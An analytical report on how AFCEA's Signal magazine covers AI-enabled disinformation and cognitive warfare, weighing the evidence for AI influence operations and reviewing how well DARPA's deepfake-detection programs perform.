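# AFCEA's Signal magazine on AI-enabled disinformation, deepfakes and cognitive warfare

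## What Signal is and what it has published on disinformation

Signal is the monthly magazine of AFCEA International, a US-based association that brings military and intelligence officials together with the companies that supply them. AFCEA also runs a website, webinars and a podcast under the brand SIGNAL Media. The magazine is unrelated to the messaging app Signal. Since at least 2017 it has published reports, opinion pieces and interviews on how hostile states use false information against the United States and its allies, and more recently on how artificial intelligence helps them do so. Its readers are officers, officials and contractors, many of whom buy or sell equipment for a living, so the coverage is a fair guide to how people in the American defence sector talk about the problem.

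### AFCEA, its members and its money

AFCEA grew out of veterans' clubs of the US Army Signal Corps, the branch that runs the army's communications. According to AFCEA, Maj. Gen. Harry Ingles and David Sarnoff of the radio company RCA founded it in May 1946 as the Army Signal Association, along with several industrialists, the film producer Darryl Zanuck and Fred Friendly, later president of CBS News. It became the Armed Forces Communications Association in 1947, added "Electronics" in 1954 and took its present name in 2018. Its purpose is still the founders' original one, to keep officers and industry talking in peacetime.

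Today AFCEA counts 30,000 individual members, 1,700 corporate members and 140 chapters. It says the individual members range from enlisted personnel and junior employees to officers and experts from government agencies, NATO and the intelligence community. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category for trade and professional associations.

The association is funded mainly by what it sells. Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications And*, a profile built from AFCEA's tax filings, lists revenue of $26.1 million for the year to September 2024. Of that, $23.7 million came from "program services", the tax form's heading for an association's main activities, and none came from donations. Conferences and meetings accounted for $11.4 million of the $25 million it spent. Revenue fell from $18.6 million in 2019 to about $13 million in each of the next two years, when the pandemic closed conference halls,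 and recovered to $22.4 million in 2022. The filing data do not list Signal's earnings separately.

Signal gets some of its income from subscriptions, which cost $40 a year for the digital edition and $59 for print and are free to AFCEA members, and some from advertisers and sponsors. AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), its brochure for advertisers, lists a circulation of 33,500 and a price of $9,800 for a full-page advertisement. Among readers on active military duty, half are officers and a third enlisted. Among readers in industry, 34% have retired from the military or government into similar private work, and 20% are chief executives, presidents or vice presidents. SIGNAL Media's online rate card shortens the officer figure to "50% are active duty military officers", which makes it sound like half of all readers rather than half of those on active duty.

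Nearly two-thirds of the audience takes part in buying decisions, according to a 2020 survey of members and subscribers.

### Five terms

Disinformation is false information that people spread in order to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. The same story can be both, depending on who is telling it. *Influenced by Disinformation* (Sanders and Roberto, 2023) recounts that during the invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, Russia promoted the idea that Ukraine housed bioweapons plants for the United States. Russia was spreading disinformation, but an American who believed the story and passed it on was spreading misinformation.

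An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state and often covert, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. In SIGNAL Media's *Disinformation in the Age of AI*, a former US intelligence official describes one example, the Russian "Internet Agency", as an office building of 500 people who posed as Americans on social media. Sherwood stresses in *Don’t be a target*, an article for the US Air Force, that such operations make it hard to tell where the content comes from.

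Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Both sides in the 2024 US presidential campaign used AI-generated images in their messaging, according to Diálogo Político (2025). A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust* describes how foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a state governor received voice messages in a cloned voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state.

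AFCEA's writers often combine misinformation and disinformation into "mis/disinformation", which leaves out intent. The second episode of Signal's podcast series on the subject distinguishes the two by intent, according to its summary in *Disinformation*.

### What kinds of item Signal publishes

The amount of reporting behind a Signal item varies enormously, and the format is the best guide to it.

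*Disinformation in the Age of AI*, a 2024 feature by staff reporters Nuray Taylor and Diego Laje, is Signal's most extensive piece on disinformation. Taylor and Laje start from a guide to foreign election interference by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology paper that found false news 70% more likely to be retweeted than the truth. They also quote seven people, of whom five work for companies, one advises CISA and one is a university researcher. The feature won a "grand award" in the APEX competition for professional publications, according to AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Brings Home APEX Awards in 2025* (2025).

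AFCEA's *Cognitive Warfare Will Be Deciding Factor in Battle* is a conference report on an August 2017 speech by Lt. Gen. Vincent Stewart, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, about the contest over how an enemy thinks and decides. It quotes no one else. Another trade outlet, C4ISRNET, covered the same speech in *DIA director* (2017), where Stewart calls war "an act of force to compel an adversary", close to the classic definition by the Prussian theorist Clausewitz. Signal's version has "an active force", so its reporter probably misheard. The two accounts agree on the substance. In both, Stewart says that the character of war is changing but its nature is not, and he calls the new kind fifth-generation warfare.

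Commentaries by AFCEA's president are opinion columns with no reporting. Robert Shea, a retired Marine lieutenant general, argued in *President's Commentary* that the United States should fight the information war in earnest.

Outsiders write the contributed articles. Under SIGNAL Media's *Writers Guidelines*, the editors prefer articles by program managers and technical experts to those from marketing departments, and they treat a piece that only promotes one product as probable sponsored content. They also forbid footnotes, which makes a contributor's claims harder to trace. Becker and Wyman's *Mis/Disinformation* is a contributed article. Hannah Becker works for the government consultancy Becker Digital, and Trisha Wyman (Wyman-Page in some of AFCEA's listings) is a retired army major who worked in psychological operations. The article's examples range from Benjamin Franklin's wartime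 tactics to deepfake scams against financial institutions.

AFCEA's committees, which are panels of members with expertise in a field, also publish. The Cyber Committee released a white paper, AFCEA's *Digital Chatter*, in March 2023. Signal ran a column by the committee under the same title to introduce it, and a webinar of the same name followed in August. These are the committee's own arguments, and no reporter tested them before publication.

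In Signal's podcasts and webinars, a Signal journalist interviews the guests. AFCEA's *Resources for Navigating Misinformation and Disinformation* collects three podcast episodes, all hosted by Kimberly Underwood, Signal's director of digital news media. Underwood also moderated the webinar. GovEvents' *Digital Chatter* (2023) lists five speakers for it, the same five who appear across the podcast episodes.

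### The items found, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Item | Format | Author or speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | *Cognitive Warfare Will Be Deciding Factor in Battle* | Conference report | Lt. Gen. Vincent Stewart |
| Undated, late 2016 or after | *President's Commentary* on information warfare | Opinion column | Lt. Gen. Robert Shea |
| March 2023 | *Digital Chatter* | White paper | AFCEA Cyber Committee |
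| About June 2023 | *Digital Chatter* | Committee column | AFCEA Cyber Committee |
| 1 August 2023 | *Digital Chatter* | Webinar | Becker, Chang, Gilligan, Norman, Wyman |
| About 2023–24 | "Going Beyond Fake News" | Podcast | Becker, Wyman |
| About 2023–24 | "Disinformation—The Influence of Foreign Actors" | Podcast | Becker, Chang |
| About 2023–24 | "Combating Misinformation Without Compromising Speech Rights" | Podcast | Norman, Gilligan |
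| 2024 | *Disinformation in the Age of AI* | Staff feature | Nuray Taylor, Diego Laje |
| Undated | *Mis/Disinformation* | Contributed article | Becker, Wyman |
| Undated, after March 2023 | *Resources for Navigating Misinformation and Disinformation* | Resource page | AFCEA |

Several of the dates are inferred. AFCEA lists the committee column beside items from June 2023. The podcasts followed the white paper that inspired them, and SIGNAL Media's *Awards Earned* lists both the first episode and the staff feature under 2024. Shea's column mentions the Brexit vote and disputed elections, including one in the United States.

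The table is incomplete. It has nothing from 2025 or 2026 and omits any Signal coverage of NATO and of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Many pages on the magazine's site are also mistitled "Enable breadcrumbs token", so an ordinary search misses them. Gaps in the table therefore don't mean that Signal ignored the subject in those years.

The table also makes the coverage look broader than it is. Seven of the eleven entries (the white paper, the column, the webinar, the three podcasts and the resource page) come from one project that began with a committee's paper, and two of that project's speakers wrote the contributed article. The magazine's monthly themes for 2026, listed in its *Media Planner*, include quantum computing, missile defence, software buying and "AI-Driven Warfare", but none is about disinformation, influence operations or deepfakes.

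### Do the suppliers' interests colour the coverage?

Signal's publisher, AFCEA, serves defence suppliers, so the magazine might overstate the threats that those suppliers earn money by meeting. AFCEA's sales material gives reason to ask whether it does. On the rate card, AFCEA's president, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, writes that SIGNAL Media carries perspectives that "influence purchasing decisions" and helps companies present their products as solutions. In *Sponsored Content*, AFCEA explains that successful sponsored content "increases or creates demand for a product or service". On the magazine's "about" page, SIGNAL Media offers to "help you achieve your marketing objectives", addressing advertisers.

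Signal sells some content that looks a lot like journalism. For $16,500, a company can buy a two-page "special interest editorial" in which a professional writer interviews its experts on a topic it chooses. A webinar moderated by a Signal staff member costs the same. Under the advertising terms that SIGNAL Media (2026) published in February, the publisher must first approve paid content, and the advertiser then has the final say over it. The outbound links in sponsored online articles carry a tag that is meant for search engines and is not visible to readers.

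None of the items in the table shows signs of being a special interest editorial. The visible commercial ties are more modest. Janes, which sells defence intelligence, sponsored one podcast episode. A podcast sponsorship currently costs $1,000. The sponsor's logo appears in the publicity, the host thanks the sponsor at the start and end, and the sponsor receives the results of one question it has the host ask the audience. This gives the sponsor inexpensive market research, but nothing close to control over what the guests say.

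Some guests also have a commercial interest in the subject. Welton Chang runs Pyrra Technologies, which uses AI to monitor social media, and Becker's firm advises government clients. Appearing also has some value as publicity. *AFCEA Resources for Navigating Misinformation and Disinformation*, a guest's blog post, thanks AFCEA for "spotlighting my research and work". This pattern applies less to the other guests, John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, and Andy Norman, who directs a research collaborative on "cognitive immunology" and wrote a book on it. In the 2024 feature, Matt Abrams of the lending firm Democracy Capital Corporation talks openly of "a lot of money that we can be making" from investment in trustworthy information. Taylor and Laje give every speaker's employer, so readers can take these interests into account when judging the claims.

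One of the magazine's strengths is its access to people who rarely talk at length to the general press. *DISA director delivers key insights on information warfare at AFCEA WEST 2024* (Villasana, 2024) reports that Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, then director of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, sat on a panel about information warfare at AFCEA's WEST conference in February 2024. Another strength is that many of its readers know the field from the inside and are well placed to catch a plain error. Section sponsors are named at the top of the page. The Cyber Edge pages have been "brought to you by" Glasswall on one version of SIGNAL Media's site and by the contractor SAIC on another (SIGNAL Media, *Disruptive By Design*). The event listing for the *Digital Chatter* webinar offered no sponsorship.

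The access that helps Signal's reporters is also part of what AFCEA sells. Its brochure for members advertises "access to senior decision-makers and influencers" alongside discounts on sponsorship (AFCEA, 2026). The editor-in-chief, George Seffers, does not claim to be detached. After the Pentagon inquired about a small robot he had covered, he said that Signal does its job well "when we help find solutions for our warfighters".

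Before the 2024 US election, Taylor and Laje wrote in their own voice that the odds were "stacked against the defense". Diálogo Político later concluded that deepfakes had not lived up to apocalyptic expectations in that year's elections. A scholarly review, *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), called the evidence on the impact of AI disinformation mixed. The feature's tone was more alarming than the evidence has turned out to justify, but this does not show that suppliers' money was the reason. Taylor and Laje also report the MIT paper's finding that people, not bots, do most of the spreading of false stories, which they would be unlikely to include if they were trying to sell bot detection.

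The market for such products barely appears in AFCEA's own figures either. In the 2020 survey, 35% of readers were evaluating or buying cybersecurity and 20% artificial intelligence, but no published category covers detecting fakes or tracking influence campaigns. A general interest in selling technology is easier to find. Stewart called on US companies to build tougher networks and Shea called automated tools essential, but neither named a product. The Cyber Committee made the most sweeping claim in the table, that mis/disinformation is "one of the most dangerous cyber threats of the modern era".

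Signal's choice of interviewees is a more likely source of distortion. It interviews people who work on the threat in the military, agencies or companies, and they seldom think their subject is overrated. Taylor and Laje quote nobody who doubts that AI fakes will do serious harm. The obvious eighth person to interview would have been a researcher who measures whether false messages change anyone's vote.

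## Cognitive warfare as a threat to national security

The boldest claim in Signal's coverage is that judgment decides wars, so the side that controls information, or destroys its opponent's ability to make decisions, will win. Lt. Gen. Vincent Stewart made this claim in his 2017 speech with commanders and their networks in mind. Robert Shea's column extended it to elections, and later contributors to Signal added AI and deepfakes. By then the usual target was the voting public, and evidence about commanders is a weak basis for conclusions about voters.

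### Stewart and Shea's argument

Stewart reasoned that a commander must "know what to do and when to do it", which takes information, a working process for making decisions and a clear head. An enemy who removes any of these leaves the commander unable to fight well, whatever weapons remain. In this new kind of war, the two sides compete for information before and during the shooting, and AFCEA reported Stewart's conclusion that those who win this fight "will win it all". He contrasted this kind of war with the previous "generation", the decentralised fight against terrorists, and warned officers against preparing for that one again.

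The conclusion goes further than the reasoning. If an army that cannot think clearly loses, then sound judgment is necessary for victory, but it may not be enough, because a well-informed army can still run out of ammunition. Stewart's remedy also addresses only part of the problem he describes. More secure networks would help against hackers but would do nothing about a false story on a public website.

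The weaker version, that a side needs sound judgment to win, has plenty of support. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, cites Iraq, where the insurgents kept fighting even though American forces never lost a direct battle with them. Davitch writes in *Building the Mental Golden Dome* that the Joint Warfighting Concept, the Pentagon's guide to designing future forces, treats cognitive advantage as a prerequisite for victory. Nine years after the speech, Stewart's position is close to official thinking.

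Shea's undated column probably appeared in 2018 or later, since it was written after the Brexit vote and mentions elections in Italy, which held no general election between February 2013 and March 2018. Shea claimed that information warfare can "demoralize or even psychologically defeat a superior force". An enemy need not break a navigation or command system if it can make troops doubt it. Once troops find false data on a network, they trust the rest of it less, and the confusion can spread through the whole force. Shea thought this worked best in combination with jamming, cyberattacks and ordinary firepower, citing Russia's conduct in Eastern Europe, but he gave no example of a superior force beaten this way.

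He was more careful about elections, saying only that information campaigns had "influenced perceptions" in Britain, Spain, Italy and the United States. He still ended by urging his country to "fully join that war".

Tanna Krewson, who designed NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, makes the fullest recent case that it threatens national security. *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (Krewson, 2025) starts with the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The evidence pointed to the Syrian government, which had crossed President Obama's "red line". Russian media, diplomats and fake accounts then suggested that someone had staged the attack or the footage. Washington hesitated and accepted a deal brokered by Russia instead of launching strikes. Krewson argues that Russia won by paralysing US decision-making before any fighting began.

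The Russian example fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Krewson acknowledges that the Russian stories drew on public mistrust left over from the false claims about Iraqi weapons. That mistrust would have existed without Russia, and Britain's parliament, mindful of Iraq, voted against strikes eight days after the attack. Krewson's example from Mozambique has a similar problem. More than 400,000 people had fled their homes in Cabo Delgado province by 2020, many of them, according to Krewson, because of online rumours spread by insurgents. But the insurgents were also assassinating local leaders, which gave people another strong reason to leave.

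### How AI entered Signal's coverage

Stewart's speech, as Signal reported it, contains nothing about AI. Shea discussed AI mainly as a way to cope with too much data, saying commanders need automated tools because people can't process it all in time. He also saw a danger that an enemy could corrupt these tools to mislead the people relying on them. Unlike deepfakes, this would deceive commanders through their own tools.

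Deepfakes entered AFCEA's coverage with the podcast series of about 2023–24. AFCEA introduced the series by stating that adversaries had already used AI, deepfake technology and machine learning to weaken trust and damage national security. The summary of the opening episode, *Going Beyond Fake News*, was more cautious, referring to AI's "potential" to extend the reach of false information. In the next episode, *Disinformation—The Influence of Foreign Actors*, Hannah Becker and Welton Chang discussed how foreign states use digital channels to divide democratic populations. According to its summary, the episode explains why these tactics "are so effective", which assumes that they work.

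The older worry that commanders could be misled remains. In August 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported a US special operations leader's warning about this. Misleading one officer for an hour might take only a single convincing message at the right moment, whereas turning millions of people against their government requires reaching many of them, and they have other sources of information and opinions of their own.

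### Is it different from propaganda?

Critics object that armies have always tried to frighten, mislead and demoralise their enemies, and already have names for these practices. Armstrong (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, argues that the new term wrongly suggests that the practice is new. Supporters reply that technology has changed the speed and reach of the old methods, and that the aim has changed too.

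NATO's definitions leave the scope of cognitive warfare unclear. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters in Virginia that plans for future wars, defined it in *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting how people think, in order to gain an advantage over an adversary. That definition is broad enough to nearly include advertising for army recruits. On a newer version of the page, the command calls cognitive warfare the fight for "cognitive superiority", made up of military and non-military activities that gain or protect "cognitive advantage". This is close to circular, and a staff officer could not use it to decide what doesn't count as cognitive warfare.

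NATO's chief scientist tried to distinguish cognitive warfare from psychological operations in *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 research report that does not represent the alliance's official position. NATO defines psychological operations as planned activities with specific objectives and approved audiences. Cognitive warfare need not have a specific audience, and the attacker may not know what behaviour will result. The aim is often chaos short of armed conflict. The difference is real, but it means that almost any result can count as a success if the attacker has no particular result in mind.

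The US Congress also found the vocabulary confusing, and the 2026 defence authorisation act directs the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and explain how it relates to information warfare and psychological operations, according to Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), which cites a Senate committee report for the order. The article builds on a definition in Rushing, Hersch and Xu's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026). Under that definition, cognitive warfare is a sustained contest over human decision-making, in which each side adapts to the other and tries to disrupt how its opponent perceives, interprets, judges and acts.

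The definition rests on the "OODA loop" of Col. John Boyd, an American strategist who divided decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages:

- **Observe:** change what the target notices or believes to be credible.
- **Orient:** skew how the target interprets it.
- **Decide:** cause hesitation or false confidence.
- **Act:** provoke a mistaken action, or none at all.

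Some effects appear within minutes or days. Others, such as a loss of trust in institutions, build up over weeks or years and make a later sudden attack easier.

This definition gives a workable way to tell cognitive warfare from propaganda. A flood of contradictory reports that delays a general's decision by six hours would count as successful cognitive warfare, even if it changed no one's beliefs. A leaflet campaign that changes what soldiers believe without making any of their decisions worse would not. Analysts could detect successful cognitive warfare by measuring delays, errors and reversals in decisions. Rushing and colleagues argue that analysts cannot tell from views and shares whether an attack has damaged anyone's decisions. Their definition is much closer than NATO's to what Stewart was talking about.

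Nobody in this debate has yet applied the test convincingly to a real campaign. Rushing and colleagues illustrate it with "Norland", an invented country whose enemy is trying to derail a logistics agreement. The Small Wars Journal article's evidence on Taiwan consists of fake accounts and false posts, the kind of measure it says the Pentagon should stop relying on. The article gives no figure for any delay in Taiwanese officials' decisions.

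Definitions of cognitive warfare keep broadening. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) includes drugs, directed-energy weapons and gene editing. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), Frank Hoffman, a retired National Defense University scholar, includes improving the thinking of one's own side. Another contributor to Small Wars Journal wants a precise definition because the generic meaning ranges from a Roman general's rumours to Cold War disinformation.

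A further article in Small Wars Journal gives a practical reason to think the label matters, even if the threat is real. If commanders call every hostile post cognitive warfare, they may design training and doctrine around an effect that nobody has demonstrated. The critics are right that most of the activity is old, but the definition based on decisions is still useful because it identifies what analysts would need to measure to assess a claim like Stewart's.

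### Taiwan, Iran and the fake Marco Rubio

Accounts of AI influence operations tend not to distinguish between how much material the attacker produced, how many people saw it and what changed as a result. Most of the available figures measure production.

Taiwan has the most data. Its National Security Bureau detected more than 45,000 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and recorded over 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. In April 2026 it flagged another 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, including AI-generated posts on defence and the economy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan*. After the Trump-Xi summit in May, it found nearly 100 accounts and more than 9,000 messages. These figures cover only what the bureau detected, so the 60% rise in detected accounts could come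 from more Chinese activity, better detection or both. An account with no followers also counts the same as a popular one.

The best evidence that Chinese disinformation has an effect is a telephone survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation. Supporters of the two main opposition parties agreed more often with rumours linked to China than supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party did. People who got their information from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns target heavily, were also more likely to agree. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the correlation significant but concedes that it can't establish causation. People who already distrust the government may simply follow pages that attack it. The institute also notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to the governing party.

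One of the most successful rumours was that the United States would take Taiwan's semiconductor industry and then abandon the island. The rumour began in Taiwan, and media groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party later exaggerated it. A survey could therefore show that many people believed it, but not how many of them China had persuaded.

AI seems to have made this work cheaper and easier to tailor. Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that collects information on individual social media users and generates propaganda to suit them. Krewson reports that the company claims to have profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The governing party still kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature.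 GoLaxy says its work has had "certain political effects", but it has a commercial interest in telling customers so.

Other assessments of China are less alarming. Hoffman cites Taiwanese research that concluded China's campaigns had not been very effective. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) examines military-theory essays published in the Chinese army's newspaper in 2023 and 2024. The essays mostly discuss practical uses of AI, such as decision support and unmanned weapons. Takagi finds that the more ambitious ideas, including direct manipulation of senior leaders, remain largely theoretical.

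The fakes from the war with Iran were more dramatic, but there is less data on them. Soon after the American strikes in early 2026, fake videos circulated of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one X user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that US Central Command replied that the ship "was not hit" and that the missiles had not come close. A pro-China account also shared a fake picture of a downed American refuelling aircraft. Collins shows that people made and shared fakes during a war and that the military felt it had to respond. But the military's denial is not evidence that the fakes changed anyone's mind, let alone a military decision.

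The impersonation of Marco Rubio was far smaller by comparison. Vandenbroeck's *AI Is Supercharging Disinformation Warfare* describes a text message to a European foreign minister in June 2025, followed by messages with cloned audio to the four other targets, but The Cipher Brief dates the episode to early July. Neither account identifies the sender, who used the messaging app Signal. A few recipients replied, perhaps because they believed the message or perhaps to check whether it was real. Neither account reports that any secret was given away or any policy changed.

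This case still fits Stewart's argument best. The sender reached five important people and needed only one of them to make a bad decision. The Cipher Brief estimates that cloning a voice takes as little as 15 seconds of recorded speech, and every minister has spoken for longer than that on television.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Experiments leave little doubt that talking to an AI can shift people's opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest set, published as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their views before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy raised it by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so if an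 ordinary model moved people ten points on a scale, a model with a 51% gain would move them about fifteen. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

This means that voters do not simply ignore a machine. But the results are less encouraging for GoLaxy, because tailoring arguments to the individual, the company's main selling point, added much less persuasive power than training and instructions did.

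In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay review existing research on generative AI and elections, without running a new experiment. They argue that alarm about the 2024 elections was overblown because it is hard to reach the intended audience and to persuade large numbers of people, and because AI targeting has had limited success in political campaigns.

The two findings are compatible. In the laboratory, researchers recruit someone, supply the conversation and ask for an opinion soon afterwards. A propagandist must first get the person's attention, then hold it while friends, journalists and the other side are talking too. A change of opinion recorded in a survey may also fade before election day or never affect a vote. Most of the fake accounts in Taiwan posted and amplified messages, which is a much weaker method than a long conversation. Chatbots that hold such conversations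 with many people would make real campaigns more like the experiments, so the poor record of past operations is only a partial guide to future ones.

Krewson and the Foreign Policy Research Institute both stress that an attacker may want to spread confusion and distrust rather than any particular belief. Experiments on political persuasion don't measure those effects. War Room gives the example of Gabon, where the mere accusation that a video was a deepfake contributed to political unrest. Fakes may plausibly do more harm by making people doubt true things than by making them believe false ones, but the counts of accounts and posts from Taiwan don't show whether this is true.

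There is even less evidence that deepfakes affect commanders. War Room suggests that nothing would disrupt an enemy's decisions better than a deepfake of a leader telling troops to stand down. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone released a fake video of President Zelensky calling for surrender, but the Ukrainian army fought on. A more convincing fake, sent privately to one isolated unit, might do more damage.

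NATO tried a more controlled version in late 2025. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, put fakes into a realistic war scenario to see how they affected experienced military planners. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* reports the conclusion that deepfakes distort perception faster than existing safeguards can respond, and that armies therefore need detection tools. The experiment suits Stewart's claim because it concerns people making military decisions. To judge the result, one would want to know how many planners changed a decision because of a fake, and how a similar group performed without any fakes.

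## Detecting deepfakes with DARPA's programs

After its experiment with NATO, Reality Defender concluded that armies need software to detect fakes. The Pentagon has funded research on such software through DARPA since 2016. The Media Forensics program (MediFor) ran until 2020 and looked for signs of tampering in images and video. Its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ended in September 2024 and looked for errors of meaning. DARPA designed another program, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), for analysts who track whole influence campaigns.

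The detectors from this work do well on some kinds of fakes and badly on others, especially newer ones. They can help people decide what to examine first, but their results are too unreliable to act on alone.

### What AFCEA's audience heard

No Signal article on MediFor, SemaFor or INCAS has turned up, and AFCEA's page of disinformation resources mentions none of the three. Some pages on the site are mistitled, and one of them may contain such an article. If none does, the omission is odd for a magazine whose readers buy and build such tools.

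Matt Turek, the DARPA manager who led MediFor, spoke about the programs at AFCEA's FedID forum. GovCIO Media's report on the talk, *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, is undated, but Turek mentioned that MediFor had largely ended the year before, which suggests 2021. He compared detection to spam filtering and warned that technical solutions "don't solve the entirety of the problem". He said the country would also need new policies and a public that looks at media with some scepticism.

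### How MediFor scored a picture

For most of its history, the US government relied on imagery from its own collection systems, so it knew where a picture came from. Phones now let anyone take and share pictures, and DARPA's *MediFor* explains that even unskilled users can alter them in ways that existing forensic tools have difficulty detecting. Experts could examine suspicious photos by hand, but only slowly, so DARPA wanted software that could check huge numbers of files automatically.

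Turek described three levels of checking at a DARPA event covered in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. Digital integrity concerns whether the pixels are consistent with one another. For example, a camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern on its pictures, and a patch pasted in from another camera's picture will have a different pattern. Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. The software can compare a moving boat's wake with the wake a real boat would make. Shadows and lighting offer similar clues.

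Semantic integrity means that a picture is consistent with what is known from other sources. MediFor's researchers took photos with reliable metadata, looked up the weather for each, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst could then compare the network's estimate for a new photo with the weather records for the place and day it supposedly shows. A mismatch might mean that someone altered the photo, or that it is genuine but its date is false.

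Each detector produced its own score, and a "fusion" algorithm combined them into one integrity score per file. Files with low integrity scores went to the front of the queue.

MediFor and SemaFor also produced models of particular people. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Turek co-wrote, reports that the software used about an hour of genuine video to learn how someone moves their head and face, and could then tell the real person from both deepfakes and human impersonators. This suits presidents and ministers, who are likely targets and appear in plenty of genuine footage. But it would not have helped the officials who received Marco Rubio's cloned voice, because the models learned from faces and did not yet include speech.

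### SemaFor and errors of meaning

Forgers can often fool a detector that relies on statistical traces by using a little more data or computing power. DARPA's *SemaFor* proposed looking for errors in meaning instead. Image generators learn from examples and can produce a face that looks perfect except for mismatched earrings. The pixels may be consistent and the earrings don't violate any law of physics, but few people wear mismatched pairs.

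DARPA expected this approach to favour the defender, who would need to find only one or a very few mistakes, while a forger would have to get every detail right. But real photos also contain oddities, such as a person with a missing earring. If the software runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly flags 1% of real photos, about 18% of real photos will fail at least one check. One oddity is therefore weak evidence, and the defender's advantage is smaller than it looks. It also shrinks as generators make fewer such mistakes.

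SemaFor gave its researchers three tasks. Detection means deciding whether a file was generated or altered. Attribution means working out where it came from, and whether that matches its supposed source. Characterisation means judging whether someone made it for a malicious purpose. DARPA (2021) named four teams for this work, led by the software company Kitware, Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley.

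News websites compress their images in distinctive ways, so one of the attribution tools uses compression settings to assign an article to one of 30 outlets. If a story carries one outlet's name but another's compression settings, it may be forged. But the tool can only assign articles to those 30 outlets, so it can't identify a forger who isn't on the list.

Christodorescu and colleagues give practical reasons for going beyond detection. The US government's legal powers to respond can depend on who made a fake. Also, once AI-generated media is everywhere, learning that a picture is synthetic won't reveal much, because advertisers and hobbyists will make most synthetic pictures. When SemaFor was new, DARPA (2019) similarly argued that knowing how and why someone made a file helps an analyst separate a serious threat from a joke.

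### INCAS and whole campaigns

Most of the activity recorded in Taiwan consisted of fake accounts and posts, many with no picture or video to examine. DARPA's INCAS program is closer to that problem, because it was supposed to give analysts better tools for recognising an adversary's campaign across many messages. DARPA's *INCAS* describes analysts writing complicated keyword searches and following trending hashtags, a process it calls "largely manual and ad hoc". Critics accuse the program of aiding censorship.

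DARPA also recognises that adversaries use true information. A campaign using only genuine photos and accurate but carefully selected facts would pass every test in MediFor and SemaFor, and an analyst could detect it only by noticing who was spreading the material and how.

### How well the detectors did

SemaFor's most impressive result came from an experiment with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Before NVIDIA released its new image generator, StyleGAN3, SemaFor's researchers tested their detectors on its images without having trained them on any of its output or knowing its design. Christodorescu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.99, meaning that the detectors rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image more than 99% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. NVIDIA held StyleGAN3 back until the detectors were available, and both came out on the same day.

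No training images could have leaked, so this is good evidence that a detector can sometimes recognise a generator it has never encountered. But StyleGAN3 was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of generator researchers already knew well. DARPA is also unlikely to get access to a foreign intelligence service's truly new design for testing.

The broadest evaluation came from Aptima, a Massachusetts company that led testing for SemaFor. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani, Bautista and colleagues report 111 tasks covering text, images, audio and video. Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025) describe the design and some of the results in *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*. Aptima ran the tools on curated sets of files and measured the probability of detection (the share of fakes caught) and balanced accuracy,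 which averages the success rates on fakes and on real files so that a tool can't score well by calling everything real. More than 300 people provided a human baseline.

The tools were good at detecting AI-generated images and consistently good at detecting synthetic audio, though they did worse when someone had "laundered" the audio. For deepfake video, the probability of detection averaged 0.71, and performance fell on material from newer generators. The probability was only 0.47 for paste splicing, a much older technique in which someone copies part of one picture into another. Someone used it in about 1902 to assemble a false picture of Ulysses Grant from three Civil War photos.

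SemaFor's own speciality was among the weakest areas. The tools could assign simple labels, such as the type of audience a message was aimed at, but they struggled to infer intent or recognise material placed in a misleading context. They had the most trouble with inconsistencies between media, such as an image and its text.

People judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time and AI-generated text 48% of the time, slightly below chance. The software was generally more accurate, so an analyst who relied on instinct instead would usually make more mistakes.

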